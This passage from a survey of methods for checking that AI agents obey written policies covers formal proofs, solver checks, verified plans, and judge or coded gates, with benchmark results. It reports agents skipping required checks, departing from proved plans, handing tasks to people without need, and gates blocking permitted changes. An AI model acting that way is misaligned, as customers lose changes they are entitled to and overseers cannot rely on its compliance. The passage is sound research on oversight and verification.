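$$\text{for all } x:\quad \text{check}(x) = \text{yes} \iff \text{Spec}(x)$$

Lean accepts or rejects the proof, and the model tries again after a rejection. An accepted proof is stronger than any set of tests because it covers inputs that nobody thought to test.

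The proof shows that the code matches the specification, but not that the specification matches the written policy. If the model misread the policy's 24-hour limit as 48 hours and used 48 in both the specification and the code, the proof would still succeed, and the check would allow cancellations that the policy forbids.

Bhat and colleagues leave this question to a person, who can read a short specification more easily than the full code. A reviewer compared all 20 rules in a telecoms policy with their specifications and found no mismatches. That is encouraging, but if each translation had a 10% chance of being wrong, all 20 would still be right about 12% of the time.

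The proof also doesn't guarantee that the check receives the right values. The system reads tool names and arguments directly, and made no errors on 14,587 calls. A small language model extracts other values from the customer's messages, such as a phone number or whether the customer is travelling. It made no errors on 398 values, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.8%. Recognising consent is probably harder. If a value is missing, the check returns "unknown" and the agent carries on, though stopping would be safer for a hard rule.

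Even a perfect translation of a policy will lack any rule that the policy itself leaves out. On τ²-Bench's telecoms tasks, checks generated from the policy raised a Qwen3 model's success rate, which mainly measures task completion, from 32.2% to 42.1%. Bhat and colleagues then inspected the model's runs on ten training tasks, added rules that the policy seemed to lack, and regenerated the checks. The success rate rose to 71.1%.

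In one case, the written policy let the agent add at most 2 GB of data to a customer's plan, but the benchmark required exactly 2 GB. A check for exactly 2 GB improves the score but is less faithful to the policy, because it would reject an agent that adds 1 GB, which the policy allows.

### Translating with several models

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Amazon Web Services offers to the public as Automated Reasoning checks, part of Bedrock Guardrails. The system checks what a chatbot tells people about a policy, not what an agent does.

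The system first translates the policy document into formulas for a constraint solver, and experts can correct the result. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models independently translate the exchange into a premise and a conclusion. The solver checks whether the translations mean the same thing, and by default the system continues only if all three agree. It then approves the answer only if the conclusion follows from the premise and the policy.

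Otherwise it reports that the answer contradicts the policy, that the premise is impossible under the policy, or that the answer is true in some circumstances and false in others. The system abstains if the translations disagree, if it can't express the exchange in the policy's terms, or if the text is too long.

In one example, a chatbot wrongly tells a visitor over 65 that $35.40 isn't enough to enter a park in the low season. Admission costs $35.75 with the ordinary senior discount, but the policy also lets visitors buy $15 of credit for $9 in exchange for a smaller discount, which brings the total to about $35.34. The solver found this combination, while two Claude models that An and colleagues tried accepted the chatbot's answer.

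An and colleagues tested the system on questions about 59 documents, using policy translations that no person had corrected. They altered some correct answers to make them wrong, for instance by removing a condition. The main result is a "soundness" of 99.4%, which they define as

$$\text{soundness} = 1 - \frac{\text{wrong approvals}}{\text{all decisions}}$$

Ten of the 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals. A system that never approved anything would score 100% on this measure, so the table also gives the two acceptance rates. The last column applies the earlier formula for the precision ceiling to a case where 30% of candidates are correct.

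| Method | Soundness | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations, all must agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 1.8% | 78% |
| One translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 4.8% | 71% |
| Judge, three votes, all must agree | 98.2% | 32.4% | 5.4% | 72% |

Requiring agreement cuts wrong approvals by almost two-thirds, but it also nearly halves the number of correct answers approved. If 30% of answers were correct, about 22% of the approved answers would be wrong, compared with 28% for the judge. That is a real advantage if it holds up, but it is far smaller than "99.4%" suggests, and the estimate is based on only 10 wrong approvals. In addition, the figures measure whether answers about a document are correct, not whether an agent followed the rules.

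Human correction helped in a small case study of Ryanair's refund policy. Before experts revised the translation, the system accepted 11 of 44 correct statements and wrongly approved 2 others. Afterwards it accepted 20 and wrongly approved none. The revision took several person-hours, and the experts had seen some of the test cases while working on it.

The system also identifies conflicting rules. Under the airline's policy, passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, but a later passage makes exceptions, such as for passengers denied boarding. The model had translated both passages as absolute rules. When someone asked about denied boarding, the solver reported that the situation was impossible and returned the two conflicting rules.

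An and colleagues report a delay of 5 to 15 seconds per answer, mostly from translating each exchange. An agent's tool calls are already structured, so a system that checks them can skip much of this translation.

### What a faithful translation would be

A translation is faithful if the text and the formula agree on every case. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this mutual entailment. If $N$ is the policy in natural language, $P$ its formal version and $S$ the set of situations that can arise, then

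$$\text{for all } s \in S:\quad N \text{ permits the action in } s \iff P \text{ permits it in } s.$$

The flight example shows how easily a translation can fail this test. The policy requires the agent to check for flown legs before it cancels. One specification requires the record to show a lookup before the cancellation. Another has the guard look up the legs itself and block the cancellation if the customer has flown one. Both protect a customer who has already flown a leg. But Plan A never makes the check, and its customer hasn't flown any legs, so the first specification rejects the plan and the second accepts it. The second is arguably the more useful safeguard, but it doesn't enforce the policy's requirement that the agent make the check.

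No program can carry out the full comparison, because $P$ gives a definite verdict in every situation, but only a reader can judge what $N$ requires, and readers may disagree. Suppose the customer asks to cancel 23 hours and 55 minutes after booking, and the agent reaches the cancellation step 10 minutes later. The rule allows cancellation "within 24 hours of booking", but doesn't specify whether the request or the cancellation has to meet the deadline. Until the airline decides, the formula has no correct verdict to match. A language model can compare the text with the formula, but its judgment can be wrong.

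Formal guarantees therefore don't cover the translation of policy into rules. *FAVA* (2026) uses a solver to decide what an agent may access. Its guarantee applies only to the formal model, not to extracting rules from text. *LEANGUARD* (2026) proves in Lean that its procedure for admitting tool calls is correct, but only relative to a specification that people have reviewed and to inputs they trust.

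Models' error rate in translation depends on the task. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a language for planning problems, had the right meaning. Models often write formulas with valid syntax but the wrong meaning, so a syntax check catches few of these errors. However, a planning problem is more complicated than a single rule, and Dantas and colleagues give most of the survey's main findings their lowest grade of certainty.

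### Partial tests

Although nobody can compare text and formula completely, several cheaper tests catch particular kinds of error.

Palumbo and colleagues review clause by clause, checking that every requirement in the text has at least one formal rule and that every formal rule has support in the text. Zwerdling and colleagues give reviewers a display that shows which sentences no rule covers. The display is good for finding omissions but less good for finding distortions, because a sentence with a wrong rule attached still looks covered.

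Generated cases can reveal where the formal rules distort the written policy. An and colleagues' solver produces situations from the rules, along with the verdict the rules imply for each, and a person decides whether each verdict is right. Cases close to a boundary are the most useful, such as a cancellation one minute before or after the deadline. Human review matters because a model that has misread the 24-hour limit will probably repeat the mistake in the test cases it writes.

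Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, use back-translation to check formalisations without human labels. A model translates a statement into a formula, translates the formula back into ordinary language, and then formalises that new text. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, the system identifies which step failed and tries to repair it. They tested the method on two Texas statutory codes.

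Agreement between the two formulas is some evidence of a good translation, but this check can miss an omission made in the first step. If the first formula leaves out the exception for business fares, the text translated back from it will also lack the exception, as will the second formula, and the two formulas will agree. Comparing the new text with the original policy would expose the omission, but someone would again have to read them both.

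Two translations of a policy are less likely to share an omission if each is made separately from the original text. *MANTRA* derives two formal versions of the same procedures, and a solver searches for a sequence of actions that one allows and the other doesn't. Someone can then decide whether the policy allows that sequence. As with panels of judges, this check misses errors when the models misread a sentence in the same way.

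People find many of the remaining errors by watching the checks run. *Soteria* (2026) reports that formalising the policy of each of three benchmarks took a few hours, but while auditing the results, the researchers found rules to correct and others to add. An organisation should expect the same, and test its checks on recorded runs before letting them block anything.

### Words that resist formal statement

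Some written rules have no exact equivalent in code because they use terms whose meaning depends on context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the examples of "sensitive" data and "harmful" actions. A customer's home address may be sensitive in an email to a stranger but routine in one to a courier. "Reasonable" and "as soon as possible" are similarly hard to translate.

One response is to replace a vague word with an exact definition, such as defining "sensitive" as a list of database fields. This makes verdicts predictable but changes the policy. The list will miss a medical condition that a customer mentions in a free-text note, and it will block a legitimate email to a courier if the email includes a listed field.

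Bhat and colleagues found that this approach made an agent safer but less helpful on a safety benchmark whose guidance includes warnings such as not to call tools before getting the necessary information. Coded checks based on this guidance raised the share of safe runs from 48.8% to 58.3%, but lowered the agent's helpfulness score from 98.2% to 95.4% on tasks it could have done safely. Extra checks generated from each request raised safety to 72.3% but lowered helpfulness to 89.3%. The researchers attribute the drop in helpfulness to checks that err on the side of caution when the policy is vague.

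A judge can take context into account, as the policy's writers expected a reader to do, but the rule then loses its guarantee, and the judge may be inconsistent or open to persuasion. A single policy can combine code with a judge. *SCOPE* (2026) translates a policy into ordinary Python in which a model answers the individual questions and the code combines the answers. For the confirmation rule, code can check that the agent asked about this booking and that the customer replied before the cancellation, so the judge only has to decide whether the reply meant yes.

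When a policy is long, giving the judge fewer rules to check lets many more compliant plans pass. In the earlier example, a judge that had to check 30 rules accepted only 21% of compliant plans. If code checked 27 of those rules without error and the judge checked the other three, 86% of compliant plans would pass, and any plan that broke one of the 27 would be rejected.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) instead attaches probabilities to uncertain facts and calculates how likely a Datalog rule is to hold. If a model assigns a 90% probability to the customer having confirmed, the system can use that figure in calculating the verdict. Someone still has to choose the minimum probability required to allow a cancellation.

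Rules that no program can check also need to be assigned to a judge or a person. ToolGuard sets such rules aside with an explanation but does not enforce them.

Changing the procedure is sometimes easier than interpreting it. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* includes built-in confirmation requests among its simple safeguards. If the airline's app shows the booking with a button labelled "Cancel this flight", pressing the button records the booking number and the time. The confirmation rule then becomes an ordering condition like the one for flown legs, and code can check it without a judge.

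## Proving that a plan obeys the rules before it runs

Once a rule is written as a specification, a program can check each action against it while the agent works, or check a whole plan before the agent acts. Checking early matters most for tools whose side effects may be irreversible. Meijer gives this danger as a reason for formal verification in *Guardians of the Agents*.

Before anyone can prove that a plan complies, the plan has to be a formal object, such as a program or a diagram that fixes which actions can happen, in what order and under what conditions. "Check the booking and cancel it if the policy allows" doesn't qualify, because an agent could carry it out in many ways and nobody could list them all. A formal plan $\pi$ allows a definite set of runs, and a proof shows that every one of them satisfies the specification $\varphi$:

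$$\text{for all } \sigma \in \text{Runs}(\pi):\quad \sigma \models \varphi$$

A gate tests only the run in progress, and only as far as the next action.

Suppose a policy requires an agent to check for flown legs before cancelling a booking. A plan does this if the customer has a business fare, but cancels without checking if the booking is less than 24 hours old. Trial runs with business fares booked last week would not reveal the problem, but an attempt to prove that the plan complies would fail because of the second branch. A proof can also cover required actions, such as reading a file back after writing it, which a gate on tool calls can't enforce.

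However, the proof doesn't cover an agent that departs from the plan, and the plan has to be complete in advance. Dantas and colleagues point out that proofs about fixed workflows don't extend to steps that an agent invents while running, and that runtime checks give guarantees only for the next step or a short sequence of steps. Their survey includes AgentProof, a tool that examined 18 agent workflows before deployment. It found structural faults in 27% of them, and 55% failed a rule about human approval.

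### Generate, test and try again

Much of the early work used Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks. Each action has preconditions (the hand can't pick up a block that has another on top), and the program VAL can exactly check plans written in the planning language PDDL.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, proposed using a language model only to generate plans and leaving the checking to other programs. Hard critics, such as VAL, test whether a plan is correct. Soft critics, which may be language models, comment on style and preferences. If a hard critic objects, the generator receives the objection and tries again. The system returns a plan only when every hard critic accepts it, so the plan is as trustworthy as those critics even if the generator is unreliable, though with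 a poor generator the system may never find a plan. With VAL as the critic, the system solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds, but only about 10% when the actions and objects had misleading names.

They also argued that language models could not serve as hard critics. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), GPT-4 revised its own Blocksworld plans until it judged them valid or ran out of rounds. It accepted 54 of the 55 valid final plans, but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones. That false acceptance rate of 84% is partly due to the loop, which ends at the first acceptance, as in *AdaPlanBench*. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) reports a later test on 500 plans, in which GPT-4 accepted 19% of the invalid plans and rejected 15% of the valid ones.

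Stechly and colleagues also compared ways of using a checker. The table shows the share of 100 problems that GPT-4 solved in Blocksworld and in graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours.

| Method | Blocksworld | Graph colouring |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 40% | 16% |
| Most common of 15 answers | 42% | 14% |
| GPT-4 criticises and revises its own answer | 55% | 2% |
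| Exact checker picks from 15 attempts | 68% | 40% |
| Exact checker picks from 25 attempts | 72% | 44% |
| Exact checker reports the first error, GPT-4 revises | 87% | 37% |

The rows where a checker picks from several attempts are the most direct evidence for using a proof as a filter. They show the results of perfect selection, because an exact checker makes no mistakes. Extra attempts still gave limited improvement on Blocksworld because the problems varied in difficulty, as in Iyengar's data, and GPT-4 must have had very little chance of solving about a third of them. Self-criticism did so badly on graph colouring because GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings.

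These figures measure task success. The claim that a language model can't check a plan no longer holds for newer models. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) gave the model the definition of every action and told it to check the preconditions step by step. Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate on small Blocksworld problems rose from 49.8% to 89.3% without an outside checker. Taking a majority vote over five critiques brought the results close to those with an exact checker.

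Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, tested whether a formal method still adds anything. They had GPT-5 either judge a written plan directly or translate it into states and transitions for a model checker, a program that searches for a sequence of states that breaks a given property. Direct judgment was right 99.6% of the time. The formal method was right 95.9% of the time, excluding the 6.9% of cases where the model checker couldn't process the translation. Some translations also passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan. Checking a translated plan can therefore be less reliable than asking a good judge. One way to avoid the translation step is to have the generator write its plan in a formal language from the start.

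### When a model writes the problem instead of the plan

A language model can also describe the problem formally and leave the planning to a solver. The solver's plan is then certain to fit the description, but the description may be wrong.

*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with direct planning. It used Blocksworld and a game about finding a coin in a house, with 100 extra constraints written by hand for each. Some constraints changed the starting position or the goal. Others restricted the actions ("If you move the red block you must move the yellow block immediately after") or the states along the way, such as how high a stack could get. Each model either wrote a plan or described the problem in one of several formal languages, with up to three chances to fix errors in the code. VAL then checked the resulting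 plan against a correct formal version of the problem that included the constraint. To pass, a plan had to reach the goal and obey the constraint, so these scores measure compliance better than ordinary planning scores do.

Adding a one-sentence constraint often halved the success rate. Even Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model in the test, lost around 30%. Direct planning did better overall than formalising, with or without constraints. PDDL3, a version of PDDL with special syntax for constraints, did worse than plain PDDL because models made more errors writing it.

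Adding constraints removed the advantage that formalising had seemed to have on problems with 50 blocks or with nonsense names for everything. With nonsense names, the success rate of the formalising methods fell by at least two-thirds. Once models could correct their syntax, most of the remaining errors were in meaning, such as leaving out a condition that the constraint needed.

A plan could also pass by luck when the model has encoded the constraint wrongly. Huang and colleagues found no such case in 20 samples and call the rate negligible, but 20 samples can't rule out a rate as high as 14%. The larger difficulty for policy work is that the model writes new rules for every problem, so nobody has time to review them. An organisation's policy stays the same from one request to the next, so people could review the rules once and have the model write only the plan.

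### Plans with every branch written out

*Soteria*, a system from researchers at Princeton University and the software company Snowflake, works this way. For each domain, people validate a set of specifications and a contract for every tool. A contract has a precondition, which must hold before the tool is called, and a postcondition, which the tool guarantees afterwards. For example, a payment tool may require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number.

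For each request, the generator writes a plan in a small, Python-like programming language. The plan consists of states, which are stages in the procedure, and transitions between them. A transition performs at most one action, such as a tool call, and may have a guard, which is a condition on the data collected so far. Every path ends either in an accepting state, where the task is complete, or in a halting state, where the agent can't safely continue.

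The generator can also reuse sub-plans for standard procedures. If a customer wants to cancel and get a refund, the main plan calls a cancellation sub-plan and then a refund sub-plan. Each sub-plan has its own contract and proof, so the proof of the main plan relies on the contracts without covering the steps inside the sub-plans.

Dafny, a program verifier, then tries to prove three things. Let $\Sigma(s)$ be a formula for everything the plan guarantees about its data when it reaches state $s$, whichever path it took.

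1. Every call is allowed. If a transition with guard $g$ calls tool $a$ with arguments $v$, the precondition $P_a$ must follow: $\Sigma(s) \wedge g \Rightarrow P_a(v)$.
2. The plan can't get stuck. At least one outgoing guard must hold in every case, so $\Sigma(s) \Rightarrow g_1 \vee \dots \vee g_n$. Dafny also checks that each state before the end is reachable.
3. Every path obeys the policy. The proof keeps an imaginary log of the calls made on each path, with their order, arguments and results, and tests every specification against the log wherever the plan can end.

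If a proof fails, the generator receives a note that identifies the failed condition and revises the plan, up to eight times.

### Where the proof fails

One of the paper's examples has the same fault as Plan A. The plan looks up the booking and works out how many hours ago the customer made it. If the answer is 24 or less, the plan cancels the booking and ends in "done". Otherwise it ends in "not permitted". The plan can't get stuck, because one of these two cases always applies.

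The specification for flown legs is

$$\forall c \in \text{Cancel}\;\; \exists d \in \text{NoFlown}:\;\; d \prec c \,\wedge\, \text{booking}(d) = \text{booking}(c) \,\wedge\, \text{result}(d) = \text{true}$$

The formula requires that, for every cancellation $c$, an earlier check $d$ on the same booking confirmed that the customer has flown no leg. On the path to "not permitted", the log contains no cancellation, so the formula holds. On the path to "done", the log contains one cancellation and no checks, so the formula is false and Dafny rejects the plan.

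It makes no difference whether this customer has flown. The repaired plan has to add the check, branch on its result, and cancel only if no leg has been flown. Adding the check and ignoring the result would not be enough, because the formula requires the result to be "true".

The agent can depart from a proved plan, and sometimes the generator runs out of attempts before producing a plan that passes. The system then uses the plan that passed the most checks. Whether or not the plan was proved, a gate tests each tool call against the contracts and specifications and blocks any call that would break one. The agent sees the plan as a list of remaining steps, which shows it what to do after a block. It may still do something harmless that isn't in the plan, such as looking up a second booking for the customer. A strict mode permits only the steps in a fully proved plan, but the main results come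 from the looser mode.

### Results on 207 tasks

The researchers tested *Soteria* on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-Bench and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long computer tasks such as managing files and editing documents. They compared it with an agent that had only the written policy, an agent whose own model judged each call, and two kinds of coded gate. The table shows the share of tasks each completed without violating a specification, first for *Soteria* and then for the best of the four alternatives.

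| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% / 50.0% | 35.1% / 20.2% | 11.6% / 2.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0% / 36.0% | 45.6% / 38.6% | 16.3% / 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% / 30.0% | 56.1% / 31.6% | 9.3% / 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% / 56.0% | 90.4% / 46.5% | 18.6% / 11.6% |

Conformance was 100% for every model on every benchmark, while no alternative exceeded 93%.

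With Claude Opus 4.6, much of the gain came from completing more tasks. Without safeguards, it completed 53.5% of the retail tasks even when violations didn't count against it, far below 90.4%. It often gathered all the information it needed and then handed the customer to a person. A plan that states which change to make, and when, seems to prevent this. Blocking actions without such a plan can instead reduce the number of tasks completed. In a τ-bench study that Dantas and colleagues review, gates stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

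The Toolathlon results are weak. With Claude Opus 4.6, the system completed 8 of the 43 tasks. The agent with no safeguards completed 13, though only 5 without a violation, so a user who cared only about the finished work would prefer it. Many of the specifications are rules of good practice, such as listing a folder before writing to it, so an agent can complete a task correctly and still violate one.

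Planning also makes conversational tasks more expensive, because the system writes a new plan at each turn. An airline task cost \$0.80 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with \$0.32 without safeguards, and with GPT-5.4-mini the cost quadrupled to about \$0.13. On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, Claude Opus 4.6 cost less than half as much as without safeguards.

The main results come from a single attempt at each task. The researchers repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, but allowed only three repairs per plan. Average success was 50.8%, compared with 48.0% for the better coded gate, and the confidence intervals overlap, so the advantage for that model may be small. All the methods used low reasoning effort on models with that setting, and more reasoning might help the alternatives catch up.

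### What the proof contributes

The researchers also added the parts of the system one at a time on the airline tasks.

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without proof | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| With proof | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| With proof and sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| With proof, sub-plans and gate | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

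Proving that the plans obeyed the rules removed only three violations for each model. The gate removed the rest, and neither model completed fewer tasks as a result.

Most of the violations that remained before the gate probably came from agents that departed from their plans, since few plans were unproved. In a separate test of sub-plans with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed every proof, and the failures were mainly syntax errors. Without sub-plans, plans were longer and only 38 of 60 passed, mostly because the generator kept failing to satisfy the policy.

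The trial didn't test a gate with an unproved plan, so it can't show how much the proof adds once a gate is in place. An unproved plan might guide the agent almost as well as a proved one. The case for the proof is stronger for duties, which the gate can check only after the run is over.

### What 100% conformance measures

The researchers define conformance as the share of tasks with no violation of the contracts and specifications, which are the same formulas the gate enforces. For rules about what must come before an action, a working gate therefore gives 100% almost by definition. The result shows that the software works, and the success rates show that agents can still complete tasks under it, but neither shows how often an agent broke the written policy.

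The 24 airline specifications differ from the policy in several places, at least in the abbreviated form that the paper prints:

- None requires the customer's confirmation. Plan D, which asks for confirmation only after cancelling, would pass every formula.
- The cancellation formula accepts any booking with travel insurance. The paper's own example plan also tests whether the customer is cancelling because of health or weather, so a plan without that test would break the policy but pass the proof.
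- The formula for compensation accepts either \$100 or \$50 per passenger. The policy sets \$100 for cancelled flights and \$50 for delayed ones, but the formula doesn't link the amount to the reason.

Another formula may be too strict because it requires the agent to check for flown legs before transferring a customer whose booking it has looked up. Plan C breaks none of the three hard rules in the flight example, but it would break this formula if it looked up the booking without checking for flown legs. Such a formula can add violations to the other methods' scores.

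People checked the specifications against the policy clause by clause. But this review covered only rules that govern changes to records and that a program can enforce from the tool calls, which may explain why confirmation is missing. The researchers also revised the specifications while auditing the results, so they tuned the rules on the same tasks that produced the scores. A fairer test would freeze the specifications first, then use new tasks and human labels.

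The proof also assumes that tools behave as their contracts describe. The system checks each result and stops if the result contradicts the contract, but it can't catch a false result that fits the contract. For example, if an outdated record leads a tool to report that no leg of a trip has been flown, the agent cancels the trip even though it has already begun.

### Using a proof to choose between plans

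*Soteria* repairs one plan until it passes, but the same proofs could serve as the filter in filter-then-rank. The generator would write several formal plans, and Dafny would reject those it couldn't verify.

The ranking step is necessary because a proof doesn't measure how good a plan is. If Plans B and C were both written in the formal language, both could pass, since handing the case to a person is a legitimate ending. A loop that stops at the first plan to pass might return C, while a filter followed by a ranking would choose B.

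Relative to the specifications, such a filter has a false acceptance rate of zero, so drawing more candidates can't increase the number of accepted plans that break them. Relative to the policy, the rate depends on what the specifications leave out. Suppose 30% of plans comply, as in the earlier examples, and one violating plan in ten breaks only a rule that has no specification. Even if the filter accepts every compliant plan, the precision ceiling is

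$$\frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.10 \times 0.70} \approx 81\%,$$

about the same as for the imperfect judge in the earlier example. If a judge then reads the plans that pass and catches nine in ten of the remaining violations, while wrongly rejecting 5% of compliant plans, the ceiling rises to about 98%. A judge would be most useful for rules such as confirmation, where the proof is silent.

The filter would also reject some compliant plans, because a proof can fail when the plan contains a syntax error or Dafny runs out of time. Only 48.5% of the plans with sub-plans passed on the first attempt, and repair raised this to 95.6%.

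Stechly and colleagues' results suggest that whether repair or fresh attempts work better depends on the task. On Blocksworld, revising after each error solved 87% of problems in 15 rounds, while choosing from 15 separate attempts solved 68%. On graph colouring, separate attempts did slightly better, and their prompts were shorter because they didn't include earlier failures. A system could combine the two by drafting a few plans, repairing those that fail, and ranking all that pass. It would still need a gate when the chosen plan runs, because agents skipped steps even when their plans had been proved.

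## Trials of working agents with judges and coded checks

When a system rejects a written plan, it loses one candidate. Blocking a working agent can do more harm, because the agent has to recover in the middle of a conversation and may fail. A gate can mistakenly let a violation through (false acceptance) or stop an action that the policy allows (over-blocking). If the agent doesn't recover from over-blocking, the customer doesn't get a change they were entitled to.

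Even a low rate of over-blocking can cause many task failures. Suppose a gate wrongly blocks 5% of permitted calls and the agent never recovers. A task that needs two such calls then fails about 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the agent completes that task in all of four trials only 66% of the time ($0.95^8$).

A gate can be right to block an action that the task requires. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a booking before asking the customer to confirm, the gate should block the cancellation until the customer agrees. Because counting blocks doesn't distinguish correct blocks from mistaken ones, the most useful trials run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the gate.

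### PolicyGuard on 50 airline tasks

In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested a judge that runs before every call that changes a record, but not before lookups. The judge, also named PolicyGuard, is unrelated to Wen and colleagues' PolicyGuard-4B. It receives the proposed call, the conversation, earlier tool results, the full policy and a checklist for that tool, which a model generated from the policy in advance. It marks each checklist item as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call. When it blocks a call, it sends the agent a few sentences explaining what is missing. For Plan A, the message should be to check for flown legs first.

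The trial used the 50 airline tasks in τ²-Bench. The agent should refuse a forbidden change in 24 of them and make a permitted change in the other 26. The same model served as agent and judge, so a weak agent couldn't benefit from a stronger judge. The table shows the share of tasks on which each agent succeeded in all four runs, with PolicyGuard, with ToolGuard's coded checks and with no safeguard.

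| Agent | Safeguard | All tasks | Refusals | Permitted changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | None | 46% | 75.0% | 19.2% |
| | ToolGuard | 52% | 87.5% | 19.2% |
| | PolicyGuard | 58% | 100% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 72% | 95.8% | 50.0% |
| | ToolGuard | 58% | 100% | 19.2% |
| | PolicyGuard | 78% | 100% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 48% | 75.0% | 23.1% |
| | ToolGuard | 44% | 79.2% | 11.5% |
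| | PolicyGuard | 60% | 100% | 23.1% |

PolicyGuard raised overall success by 12 points for GPT 5.4, 6 for Claude and 12 for Gemini, while ToolGuard changed it by +6, −14 and −4. With 50 tasks, 6 points is only three tasks. The 95% interval for PolicyGuard's gain runs from 2 to 24 points for GPT 5.4 and from 0 to 26 for Gemini, which just includes zero. For Claude, Kang and colleagues ran four more trials and measured average success per task, which rose by 4 points (0.5 to 7.5). PolicyGuard's lead over ToolGuard is clear for Claude and Gemini, but the interval for GPT 5.4 includes zero.

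Across the three agents combined, PolicyGuard helped mainly on refusals, where it gained 13 tasks and lost none. On permitted changes it gained 7 and lost 5, which could easily be chance. The judge stopped forbidden changes without making permitted ones noticeably harder.

Like other τ²-Bench scores, these don't detect Plan A's kind of fault, so Kang and colleagues also counted how often an agent made a change after skipping a required lookup. On tasks that called for a change, PolicyGuard reduced the share of executed changes that lacked a required lookup from 14.7% to 4.2% for Claude, but only from 33.8% to 29.1% for GPT 5.4 and from 18.5% to 15.9% for Gemini.

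### What the judge needed to see

One test removed the conversation from what the judge could read, using GPT 5.4 and a version of the judge without the checklist. The agent then completed none of 104 runs that called for a permitted change, compared with 26.0% when the judge could read the conversation. Success on refusals rose slightly, from 95.8% to 99.0%, so measuring only refusals would have favored the judge that couldn't read the conversation.

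Removing the policy text and leaving only the checklist did less damage. The share of calls blocked rose from 44.1% to 60.1%, and success on permitted changes in single trials fell from 44.2% to 28.8%. This version also had a stricter instruction, to block whenever any checklist item was unmet, so the extra blocking can't all be attributed to the missing text.

The checklist seems to help too. With the policy text and no checklist, each agent gained only 2 points over having no safeguard. But the evidence is weaker, because the intervals for the checklist's added benefit include zero for Claude and Gemini. A separate judge also did better than self-review. When GPT 5.4 reviewed its own calls with the same policy and checklist, it succeeded in all four trials on 50% of tasks, compared with 58% under PolicyGuard.

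Kang and colleagues compared the generated checklist with the policy's 43 requirements and found that it stated 34 exactly, covered 8 partly and left out one, a ban on changing cabin class after part of the trip has been flown. It also gave a free-baggage allowance as three bags instead of four. Five of its 48 items were stricter than the policy, which makes a judge more likely to block plans the policy allows.

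Individual cases show both errors. One judge allowed a change because it relied on the agent's claim that a \$200 gift card covered a \$192 fare difference, rather than on a tool result. The booking system rejected the payment, so no harm followed. Another judge blocked a change after the customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead," because the reply wasn't the single word "yes". The agent completed that task in all four trials without the judge, but in only one with it.

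With GPT 5.4, PolicyGuard added about a cent and 13 seconds to each conversation. Using the smaller GPT 5.4-mini as the judge removed most of the delay, but overall success fell from 58% to 52%.

### Why the coded checks lost

In single trials, ToolGuard lowered overall success for all three agents, by 6.5, 23.0 and 19.0 points. GPT 5.4 gained on the four-trial measure only because its results became more consistent. ToolGuard blocked 71% to 79% of attempted changes, while PolicyGuard blocked 37% to 58%.

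The main thing they lacked was the conversation. They weren't limited to the arguments of a call, because they also looked up records, an estimated 7 to 10 times per run on tasks that called for a change. But a record doesn't show whether the customer said yes. Kang and colleagues proved what a guard loses if it sees only the call. Let $A$ be the call, let $Y$ be 1 if it complies and 0 if not, and let $p$ be the probability that it complies, given the call and everything that came before. The smallest possible average squared error for a guard $g$ that sees only $A$ is

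$$\min_g \mathbb{E}\big[(Y-g(A))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(p \mid A)\big].$$

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even when a judge reads everything. The second is the uncertainty added by not seeing the history. If 70% of identical cancellation calls follow a confirmation and 30% don't, the history shows which calls comply, so the first term is 0 and the second is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A guard that can't see the history and must answer yes or no has to either allow all the unconfirmed cancellations or block all the confirmed ones.

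Missing information can't be the whole explanation, because a guard could ignore the rules it can't check. Faulty code may have contributed. In Zwerdling and colleagues' own tests, ToolGuard's guards failed more often on permitted requests than on forbidden ones. The wording of the block messages also mattered. ToolGuard returned a fixed error message, and agents tended to retry blindly, so it lengthened conversations 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as PolicyGuard did.

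These results don't count against code that has access to more information. Zwerdling and colleagues' design lets a guard use the conversation, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge in their later paper, but the guards in this trial didn't receive it. By Kang and colleagues' classification, 14 of the 43 airline requirements need only the call, 10 need the result of an earlier lookup, and 19 depend at least partly on what someone said. Code with access to past results could therefore cover 24 of the 43.

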